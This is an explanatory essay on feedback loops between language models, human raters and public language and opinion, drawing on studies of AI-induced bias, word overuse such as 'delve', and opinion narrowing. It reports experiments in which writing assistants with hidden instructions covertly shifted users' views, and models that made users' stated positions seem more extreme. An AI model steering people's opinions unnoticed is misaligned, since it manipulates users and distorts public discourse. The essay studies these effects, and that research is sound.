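The closest test comes from Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on all ten samples of one particular mixture. The researchers then switched it off and had people sort 25 more samples alone. In their third experiment, with 243 participants, the error rates on that mixture were:

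| Group | With the AI on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that had never had the AI. People who had used the AI were also more likely to classify samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its mistake, although they had never seen such samples while using it.

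Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people kept. Their second experiment supports this, since warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones after the AI was gone. The third is less convincing because, although the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI, it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

The effect is not limited to anonymous online participants. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave a very similar task to 86 medical students, half of whom had help from a simulated AI. The assisted students made more of the AI's type of error than the unassisted students, both while they had its advice and after they lost it. In both studies, however, the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the results show that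 the bias can last some minutes after the advice ends, but not whether it would still affect labels produced a week later.

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested people who were already biased. In four experiments with 782 participants, people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Stereotyped recommendations made their choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that went against gender stereotypes had a weaker effect, but still removed the initial bias and even reversed it. Because the recommendations were on the screen while people chose, the experiments cannot show whether people changed their judgement or only deferred in the moment, which is also the problem with suggested labels.

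### From half-second faces to paid rating

A person who sees 12 faces for half a second has little information and no way to check it, so a confident partner is unusually persuasive. Someone who compares chatbot answers can reread them or look up a fact, but this difference matters less than one might expect. Unassisted participants found the tissue task easy, yet Vicente and Matute report that people who had the AI picked up some of its bias, even though they often noticed its errors and estimated their frequency quite well.

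A bigger difference is what people see. Participants saw the classifier's label for every array, whereas a chatbot rater judges the model's own answers and is not usually told which one the model rates higher. The image-generator experiment is closer to the rater's situation, because people looked at a model's output and then made their own choices. Those choices shifted by about 7 points relative to the control group, measured right after participants had viewed pictures on 100 screens. Professional raters see far more output over much longer periods, which could strengthen the effect or give them time to notice and correct it.

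Experience may also help. Keith Dreyer, of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute, said in Scientific American that the premise of an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, published in 2023, "is not consistent with medical imaging."

A case from a Toronto children's hospital suggests that professionals can change too. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner there who read kidney ultrasounds almost daily and oversaw an AI model that predicted how serious each case was. The model was on silent trial, so its predictions were not meant to guide care, but she learned to anticipate them. Over three years, the share of her patients whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%. The research team attributes the change to her exposure to the model and considers it an improvement. But the case involves one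 person and no comparison group, and three years of practice might have changed her referrals anyway.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of questions. Before ChatGPT's release, the two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87. If forecasters had since been absorbing the models' biases, the correlation should have stayed high or risen, but it fell to −0.28. The mix of questions may have changed, so this is weak evidence against the laboratory result. The earlier correlation also shows that people and models can share errors without models influencing people, because the models learned from human writing.

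A firm could test its own raters directly. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" as the difference in results between people who have just lost an algorithm's help and people who never had it. To measure it, they propose randomly assigning people to start and stop using the algorithm at different times, with some using it throughout and others never. Such designs are still unusual. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that repeated use changes people's behaviour.

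## The word "delve": from raters to chatbots to human speech

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier in their face experiment, but researchers can follow a word further around the loop because they can count it in writing and speech from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The best-known case is "delve". In biomedical abstracts, "delves" appeared about once per five million words in 2020 and almost 70 times as often in early 2024, according to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024). "Delve" is one of 21 words, including "intricate" and "underscores", that spread quickly in those years for no scientific reason and that ChatGPT used far more than human authors did.

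Juzek and Ward suspected that ChatGPT overused the 21 words because of the people who rated its answers. The words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and earlier research abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model had probably not just copied their frequency from its training data. The researchers also checked samples of English from around the world and found no variety in which the words were especially common, though the samples were small. This result does not support the popular theory that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that African raters passed it on.

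### Whether raters like such words

In a later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Base was trained only to continue text, while Instruct went through further training stages, one of which used preference labels. Each version received the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Base, and the verb "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

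Preference training may not account for these words, because the two versions also differ in other ways. A few words are on the list by accident, such as "radar", which is there because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar.

To find out whether raters like such words, Juzek and Ward had Instruct write hundreds of short abstracts on each of 50 topics. They discarded every text that contained any of the 21 words from their earlier study, including "delve", because participants might recognise them. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of about equal length, each with one text containing many of the words Instruct favours and one containing few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nine in ten were from Africa. Almost half of the participants failed attention checks or other quality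 controls. The rest gave 4,039 ratings and preferred the word-rich text in 52.4% of them.

By the paper's main test, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments. But the test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant gave about 19 of them. The paper also fits a model that allows for this, and that model's standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points. This puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split. The preference may well be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The word-rich texts may also have differed in other ways that the researchers didn't notice.

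### How a slight preference could become a habit

A preference this weak would still matter, because training can enlarge it. In the formula for the RLHF optimum, a 52.4 to 47.6 split in votes corresponds to a reward gap of log(52.4/47.6), or 0.096. With a penalty k of 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a word-rich text over the other kind by exp(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8. If the starting model wrote both kinds equally often, the trained one would write the word-rich kind 87% of the time.

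This is only an illustration, because the value of k is arbitrary (at 0.1 the factor would be 2.6) and Juzek and Ward picked pairs that differed as much as possible.

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on a few points in the votes. After the experiment, Juzek and Ward noticed that participants had reacted differently to pairs in which the word-rich text contained "nuanced". Judging by the averages, there were about eight such pairs.

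| Pairs | Votes for the word-rich text | Effect on its odds at k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 52.4% | 6.8 times higher |
| Without "nuanced" | 54.5% | 37 times higher |
| With "nuanced" | 46.6% | 15 times lower |

Participants may have noticed "nuanced" and judged the text worse for it. The pairs containing it also had the largest differences in vocabulary, so participants may have disliked seeing so many of these words at once. Either way, the votes differ by eight points between a model that crams its texts with such words and one that avoids them.

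OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward spreading a word. It reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and examples containing the words turned up in the training data for GPT-5.5. The report doesn't mention human raters, so it leaves open where the reward's preference for these words came from.

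The evidence is more mixed for "rather than", which appears seven times as often in 2026 papers on natural language processing as in those from 2019 (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*). Raters in public preference datasets favoured answers containing the phrase, and so did open reward models. Yet when the researchers had Tülu 3, an open model, write papers at three stages of its training, it used the phrase no more after preference training than before. Only recent commercial models, whose preference data is secret, used it heavily. Raters' approval of a phrase does not by itself predict that a model trained on preferences will overuse it.

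### From chatbots to unscripted speech

A rise in "delve" in published papers doesn't show that people have adopted the word, since ChatGPT may have written some of the text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied conversation. The 2026 version of their *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) uses 824,634 podcast episodes that automatic filters classified as unscripted dialogue. For each month, the researchers calculated the share of episodes in which someone said "delve".

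They then needed to estimate what that share would have been without ChatGPT. For this they used the synthetic-control method, which builds a stand-in for the word out of other words:

1. Take words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids, and leave out close synonyms of "delve", which people might swap for it.
2. Keep the 100 whose use rose and fell most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
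3. Find the weighted average of those words that best matches "delve" over the same six years.
4. Follow that average past the release date and compare it with the actual use of "delve".

| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its stand-in, 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
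| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |

The 95% interval for the 44% rise runs from 22% to 63%. As a check, the researchers treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it, and none departed from its own stand-in as sharply as "delve" did. In sports podcasts, use of "delve" fell slightly over the same period.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly declined. The effect disappeared when Yakura and colleagues reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in earlier months. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech with the same result.

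The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, which nobody can verify. It also does not show how the words reached the speakers. A podcast guest who says "delve" may have used ChatGPT, read papers written with it or picked up the word from a colleague.

To test the direct route, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. Unknown to them, the chatbot described pictures using only one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After each round, participants described the picture aloud, using the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Finally, they chose between the two words for each picture and picked the chatbot's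 63% of the time, where 50% would have meant no influence. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

That last choice most resembles a rater's vote. But "mug" and "cup" are equally good words, while a rater compares whole answers that differ in many ways that matter more. The test also came only minutes after the game. It shows that a chatbot can change which word a person prefers, but not that the change would last until the next day or decide a vote between two answers.

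### "Delve" goes out of fashion

By early 2026, podcast speakers were using "delve" less often than the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT. The decline began around the middle of 2024, when the word was becoming notorious as a sign of AI writing.

In research papers the decline started slightly earlier. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of almost 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work. Use of "delve" and "intricate" began to fall in April 2024, within weeks of other researchers naming such words as signs of ChatGPT's involvement. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours but few readers would find suspicious, kept rising. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were still using chatbots but avoiding or removing the giveaway words. The decline began before the May release of GPT-4o, which others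 had credited for it.

This timing is not decisive, because the models were also changing. Yakura and colleagues had several models polish older arXiv abstracts. GPT-3.5 raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by a factor of about 380. A version of GPT-4 Turbo released on 9 April 2024 raised them by a factor of 100, and GPT-4o by a factor of 40. GPT-5 lowered them. Authors who switched to newer models would therefore have published fewer "delves" even if they had never heard that the word was considered suspicious.

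Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, consider both explanations plausible. In 2.5 million full papers, they found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Only 71 words rose and then fell like this, while 796 others surged after 2022 without following that pattern. "Underscore" was one of those 796, and *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) also found it still rising in 2025. Yet its use declined in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release. Apparently, LLM use can keep spreading a word in papers even if people don't adopt it in speech.

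Unscripted speech is better evidence of avoidance, since speakers have to supply the words themselves. If they had just stopped coming across "delve", its use should have returned to the expected level, but it fell below that. They might have been copying newer models that avoid the word. However, Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in speech for the words that early ChatGPT avoided, so deliberate or half-deliberate avoidance seems more likely. The size of the drop is uncertain. For the sample across all categories, the 95% interval runs from −57% to −7%, and the estimate relies on projecting the trend in the word's use more than three years past ChatGPT's release.

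Raters may have turned against the word as well. In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of ChatGPT-written abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. When the abstract with the words opened with a sentence such as "This article delves into", participants chose the other about 58% of the time. They showed no clear preference when it opened differently. ChatGPT had to force the words in, which probably made some abstracts clumsy, but that should have counted against them whichever way they opened. More seriously, Juzek and Ward, who call the experiment exploratory, decided to separate the "delve" openings only after noticing how many there were, and they had just 607 ratings for the two groups together.

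### Imitation and aversion

Exposure to a model's habits can thus lead people to imitate a word because it has become familiar, or to avoid it because they have learned where it comes from. Their response probably depends on whether they recognise the word as a machine's. Almost nobody in the guessing game did, and most participants imitated the chatbot. Frequent users of ChatGPT, by contrast, learn to recognise its writing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (2025) found that vocabulary was a leading clue, mentioned in 53.1% of these users' explanations.

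Readers seem to dislike the telltale signs of AI writing more than AI's involvement. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants liked an abstract edited by a language model best, while human-written and fully machine-written abstracts got 27–28% each. A model can therefore keep readers' approval by avoiding the few words they have learned to distrust.

The two responses also have opposite effects on later models. Raters who have picked up a model's vocabulary will tend to vote for answers that use it, and a model trained on those votes will use it more. Raters who have grown tired of it will vote the other way, so the next model will use it less. When a pool contains both kinds of rater, their votes may cancel out. If half the raters prefer the answer with more of this vocabulary by 60 to 40 and the other half reject it by the same margin, the votes split evenly and the reward model learns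 no preference about the vocabulary.

Either response makes scores from different years hard to compare. An answer from 2023 that opens with "Let's delve into" would probably score lower with today's raters than it did then, even if they cared just as much about accuracy. A newer model's answer could beat it partly because its vocabulary is less dated.

Raters may also be slow to penalise a habit because they judge one answer at a time. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" looks careful in a single answer and becomes irritating only with repetition. A typical paper from 2019 didn't contain "rather than", while papers from 2026 use it eight times on average. Two of the researchers judged individual uses without knowing which papers they came from. Each found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but that is enough for roughly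 half of the 2026 papers to contain at least one annoying use.

### Links that rest on inference

Together, these findings describe a loop from raters to chatbots to human speech, but they come from different people, models and words. Even the first step is uncertain, because no experiment has shown that raters liked "delve". Raters disliked the word in Juzek and Ward's earlier study, and the pair removed it from the texts in their later one.

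| Link | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Raters read model outputs as part of their job | That they met "delve" often enough for it to affect them |
| Change | Chatbot users adopted its words for some minutes; podcast speakers adopted "delve" and later dropped it | That the raters who train models changed in the same way |
| Record | Participants voted against abstracts that opened with "delve" | That earlier exposure to AI writing caused those votes |
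| Reuse | GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do | That raters' votes taught it to |

The last inference is especially doubtful, because a company can get rid of a word without its raters. To curb its models' mentions of goblins, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured them and filtered the words out of its training data. It may have treated "delve" in a similar way. If so, engineers caused the word's decline in GPT-5, and the feedback loop was never completed.

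No study has followed the same raters through the full feedback loop. Zamaraeva and colleagues come closest to observing raters change, but they trained no model on the results. Their two annotators judged a main set of 1,000 uses of "rather than" and later a smaller set. One annotator found 11.5% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in the later set, and reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The other annotator's share fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

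## Chatbot use and the narrowing of opinion

Raters' opinions affect their ratings, as does their taste in wording. A rater comparing two chatbot answers about nuclear power or school exams will judge them partly by what she already believes, and she may have formed that belief while using a chatbot. If many raters get their beliefs from the same few models, they will agree more often with one another and with the models they are rating.

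Persuasion causes this homogenisation only if it brings differing opinions closer together. A chatbot that moved everybody's opinion by the same amount in the same direction would leave people as divided as before.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 Americans reply to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third of them, chosen at random, wrote alone. The others wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. Participants could accept its suggestions word by word, ignore them or ask for new ones.

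Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

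In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile of the control group. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose own view differed from the assistant's slant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

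The team got the same result with a second topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, had 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less than those of people who received the suggestions.

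The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks beforehand, so the researchers could see how each person's views changed. Participants moved towards the assistant's position on topics such as the death penalty and fracking, while the control group did not. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Warnings had worked better in Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue samples, perhaps because participants there could check the AI's advice against the picture, which isn't possible with an argument about the death penalty.

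*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests how the influence works. Interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions indicate that reading and judging AI suggestions becomes a central part of writing and replaces some of the writer's own thinking. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

These assistants were much more one-sided than an ordinary chatbot. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested argued for its assigned side. The researchers also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shift may fade. Suggestions don't always change what people write, either. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which stories kept their stereotypes even when the model suggested words that went against them.

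The assistants in the 2023 experiment also pushed the two groups that used them in opposite directions. Opinionated assistants would narrow public opinion only if most of them leaned the same way.

### Preferring the AI's paragraph

Real assistants do lean the same way in at least some respects. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political propositions each. For every proposition, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote its own paragraph based on the participant's rating, reasons or paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time.

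Participants preferred the AI's paragraph in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. In about half of the cases where they chose the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, writers seemed 4.5 points more politically extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry. On 22 of the 29 attributes, readers' impressions of the writers varied less when the writers used AI than when they wrote alone. For example, writers who had seemed unsure of themselves gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

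Readers would therefore get a distorted picture of public opinion even if no writer had changed her mind. The distortion may also spread, because other readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found AI writing more persuasive when it distorted more. Using a different company's model would not help much, because all three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, and no two models clearly shifted any attribute in opposite directions.

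Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it did not change which paragraph they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve their position did not help either. When the researchers steered the AI with reward models trained on their data, the text had fewer of the distortions that writers objected to, but writers were less willing to accept it.

A writer's choice between the two paragraphs has the same form as a preference label. A company that trained on such choices would probably reinforce the distortion, since less distorted text received less approval.

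### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to millions of users, and then learn from users who have heard them. The paper hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly dislodge.

The paper's mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users who want to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user takes a noisy measurement, tells the AI her current estimate and how sure she is of it, and receives the AI's pooled estimate. She treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains her own earlier reports, so she counts her evidence twice. The AI then pools these overconfident beliefs before the next round.

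Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies confidence by:

(N − 1) · a · b

If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and the estimates approach the truth. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while the confidence justified by real measurements grows only linearly, so new measurements soon carry almost no weight. With 100 users, this happens if a and b are both even slightly above 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person less weight in a larger group.

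In this model, "false" means only "not exactly right." If the AI just pools what users report, the group settles on an average of their early measurements. With 100 users whose errors are independent, that average would typically be off by no more than a tenth of a single user's error, so the group would be nearly correct but far too confident. Lock-in does more harm when early users share a mistake, because averaging does not remove it and later evidence comes too late to correct it.

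Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop using natural-language conversations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority they consulted, who knew only what they had said. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of four topics had converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

The agents' move to the extremes is surprising, because on one topic the average opinion started near 0.5 and simple pooling would have kept it there. The way GPT-4.1-Nano summarised or revised opinions must have pushed the group to one side, and it affected all 100 agents alike because they were the same model. The agents also never received new evidence. Real people differ more from one another and sometimes look up new information.

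### What ChatGPT users talked about

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models. It covers 167,062 users over about a year. After removing conversations that looked automated, they used language models to extract short concepts, such as "climate change", from what people wrote. They arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, and focused on the 2.5% that concern morality, politics or religion.

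Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts by drawing two concepts at random from users' messages. Let T be the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in the smallest branch that contains both. Then:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T)

The result is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if every pair consists of the same concept twice.

Close pairs dominate this average. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, if one pair in a thousand consists of the same concept twice and all the others are unrelated, diversity is about 0.45 instead of 1. A single popular subject can therefore lower the score considerably. The measure also records only which concepts people mention, so two users who argue for and against abortion count as identical if both mention only abortion.

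The researchers expected diversity to turn downwards whenever the website switched to a new GPT version, which OpenAI would have trained on more recent human data. They tested this with a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the period before the switch and another to the period after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly on the switch date. Gradual changes, such as a growing audience, should not change the slope abruptly. In the table, p is the chance of a result at least this strong if nothing had really changed.

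| Test on moral, political and religious concepts | Diversity | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 conversations | Fell | below .05 |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 conversations | Rose | below .05 |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turned down | below .05 |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turned down | below .05 |
| Slope at the switch to GPT-4-0125-preview | Turned down | below .05 |
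| Same heavy users, after each further update | Fell | .07 |

All three switches fit the hypothesis, although the result for GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 was unclear on several other measures. The year-long trends fit less well because they went in opposite directions for the two models.

To check whether each new version had simply attracted different people, Qiu and colleagues followed 181 of the most active users (last row), allowing for differences in language, conversation length and many other factors. Each update was associated with a small drop, about a tenth of a standard deviation, in the diversity of a user's concepts. Five other measures of diversity also gave negative estimates, but only two were statistically significant and one was practically zero, so the effect on individuals may not be real.

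### Other reasons for the drop

Users may also have moved some kinds of work from GPT-4 to the cheaper GPT-3.5, which would help explain why diversity fell in one and rose in the other. Qiu and colleagues think this is unlikely to account for such a large difference in moral and political concepts, but they have not ruled it out.

News is another possible explanation, since an election or a war can make thousands of people bring up the same subject in the same week. Two of the three switches were to versions that OpenAI released in January 2024, so those two switches may not be independent tests.

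A harder objection to answer is that a new version behaves differently from the day it is released, and what people type depends on the replies they get. If the new version is more cautious about politics, its users may drop the subject sooner, and their messages will become less diverse although nobody has changed an opinion. Following the same users over time does not solve this problem, because they all switch to the new version too. The drop in diversity would look the same whether or not OpenAI had trained the new version on data from people influenced by the previous one, and there would be no feedback loop without that training.

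The WildChat results are therefore modest evidence that people's topics narrowed after updates, and weak evidence that a feedback loop caused this. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run more easily than anyone else.

Writing experiments show that using the same AI assistant can make people's ideas more alike. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), 247 participants each wrote two essays. Those who had help from one language model produced more similar ideas than those who had none, but ideas were as varied with help from two different models as with no help. How long the effect lasts is less certain, but *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a review of many such studies, says it may persist after people stop working with the AI.

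### Groups that kept their variety

Other experiments found that adding AI to a group of people made the group's work more varied. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) passed a short story about a lost key through networks of 25 positions for 25 rounds. In each round, a person or GPT-4o chose a neighbour's version and elaborated on it. Networks of people stayed close to the original story. Networks of GPT-4o began with varied stories but drifted towards cosmic themes and lost some of their diversity. Mixed networks gained diversity and were the most varied by the end.

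*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a follow-up with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents, confirmed the pattern and found that people in mixed networks wrote more varied stories than people who interacted only with other people. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups also performed best and kept their guesses diverse.

However, the result of this comparison depends on the task. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found that stories by people were much more varied than stories by AI, the reverse of what Shiiku and colleagues found in their early rounds. This may be because its participants first wrote their own stories instead of all revising the same one. Making up stories also differs from holding opinions, since a writer can borrow a strange idea without believing it.

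Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a similar network for a factual question, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Participants chose the statement they thought their neighbours were most likely to agree with, then reworded it. After eight rounds, polarisation was 0.45 in the human network and 0.20 in the mixed one. Networks made up only of xAI's chatbot Grok averaged 0.36.

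The researchers define polarisation as the variance of opinions, so a less polarised group is by definition a less varied one, and their result is an example of narrowing. The result may also be due to chance, because they ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and its final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, larger than the gap between 0.45 and 0.20.

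Narrowing isn't always a loss. In the mixed network, statements denying that red meat is harmful disappeared, while affirmative and neutral ones remained. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies red meat as probably carcinogenic, so the group may have learned something. A chatbot that convinced people that the Earth orbits the Sun would also reduce the variety of opinion. A fall in diversity alone doesn't show whether people are converging on a truth or a mistake, and many political and moral questions have no agreed answer to check against.

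People can also recover from a shared mistake. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which visitors to a website could see how often others had downloaded each of 48 unknown songs. Songs that were popular early on tended to become more popular. But in 15 of the 16 groups that saw these counts, later downloads were closer than earlier ones to the songs' real appeal, as measured by what people chose when they saw no counts. Groups of language models corrected themselves much less reliably in a similar test. Lock-in is therefore less likely where people have their own firm preferences and act on them.

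### Raters who share their errors

Testers average many ratings because they expect individual errors to cancel out. One rater may be too generous and another too harsh, so the average comes close to the right score. This works only if the raters' errors are independent.

Suppose that n raters score the same answer. Each score equals the right value plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of c. The variance of the sum of the scores has two parts: n·s² from the raters' individual errors and n(n − 1)·c·s² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

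s²/n + c·s²·(n − 1)/n = s² · (c + (1 − c)/n)

If c is zero, this is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below c·s², however many raters the company hires.

The difference between two raters' scores has a variance of 2s²·(1 − c), which shrinks as c grows. Raters with correlated errors therefore agree more, as did the annotators who saw the same suggested labels. The next table shows the effects for 100 raters whose errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column gives the error a tester would calculate from the spread of the scores if she assumed the raters were independent.

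| Correlation of errors | Typical gap between two raters | True error of the average | Error the tester would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the panel is no more accurate than three or four independent raters, although its scores look slightly more precise than before.

In large panels, even a tiny correlation between votes matters. If two models are equally good, 1,000 independent votes will typically split within 1.6 percentage points of even. With a correlation of just 0.01, the typical deviation rises to 5.2 points, about the same as with 91 independent votes.

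The risk to a panel's average comes from correlated errors rather than correlated opinions. If raters all learn the same fact from a chatbot, they will agree more and be right more often, and their average will improve. But the average can get worse even when every rater improves. Suppose that using a chatbot reduces each rater's typical error from 10 points to 8 but raises the correlation between raters' errors from 0 to 0.3. The error of a 100-rater average would then grow from 1.0 to 4.4 points.

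It is unknown how strongly chatbot use correlates the errors of paid raters. The experiments on opinionated assistants make some correlation plausible, at least on contested questions and shortly after raters use a chatbot. If raters pick up a shared error from the model they are testing, they will also tend to favour that model's answers.

Recruiting raters who use different chatbots could help, because errors learned from one model could partly cancel those learned from another. If half the raters used one assistant and half used another, and the two had unrelated biases of equal size, the variance due to shared error would halve. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest a smaller benefit in practice, since the three assistants they tested distorted people's writing in much the same way.

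## Arena voters who grow stricter over time

Raters' standards can also shift together. If they all expect a little more each month, an unchanged model's scores will fall, and the company that runs it may look for a fault that isn't there. Chatbot users often complain that their assistant has become dumber. Sometimes they are right, because companies update models without renaming them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the users' standards had changed.

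The study covers votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Arena, the public comparison site then called Chatbot Arena. Every major AI lab uses Arena's rankings, as Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and paid evaluations now bring in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

### The fourth button

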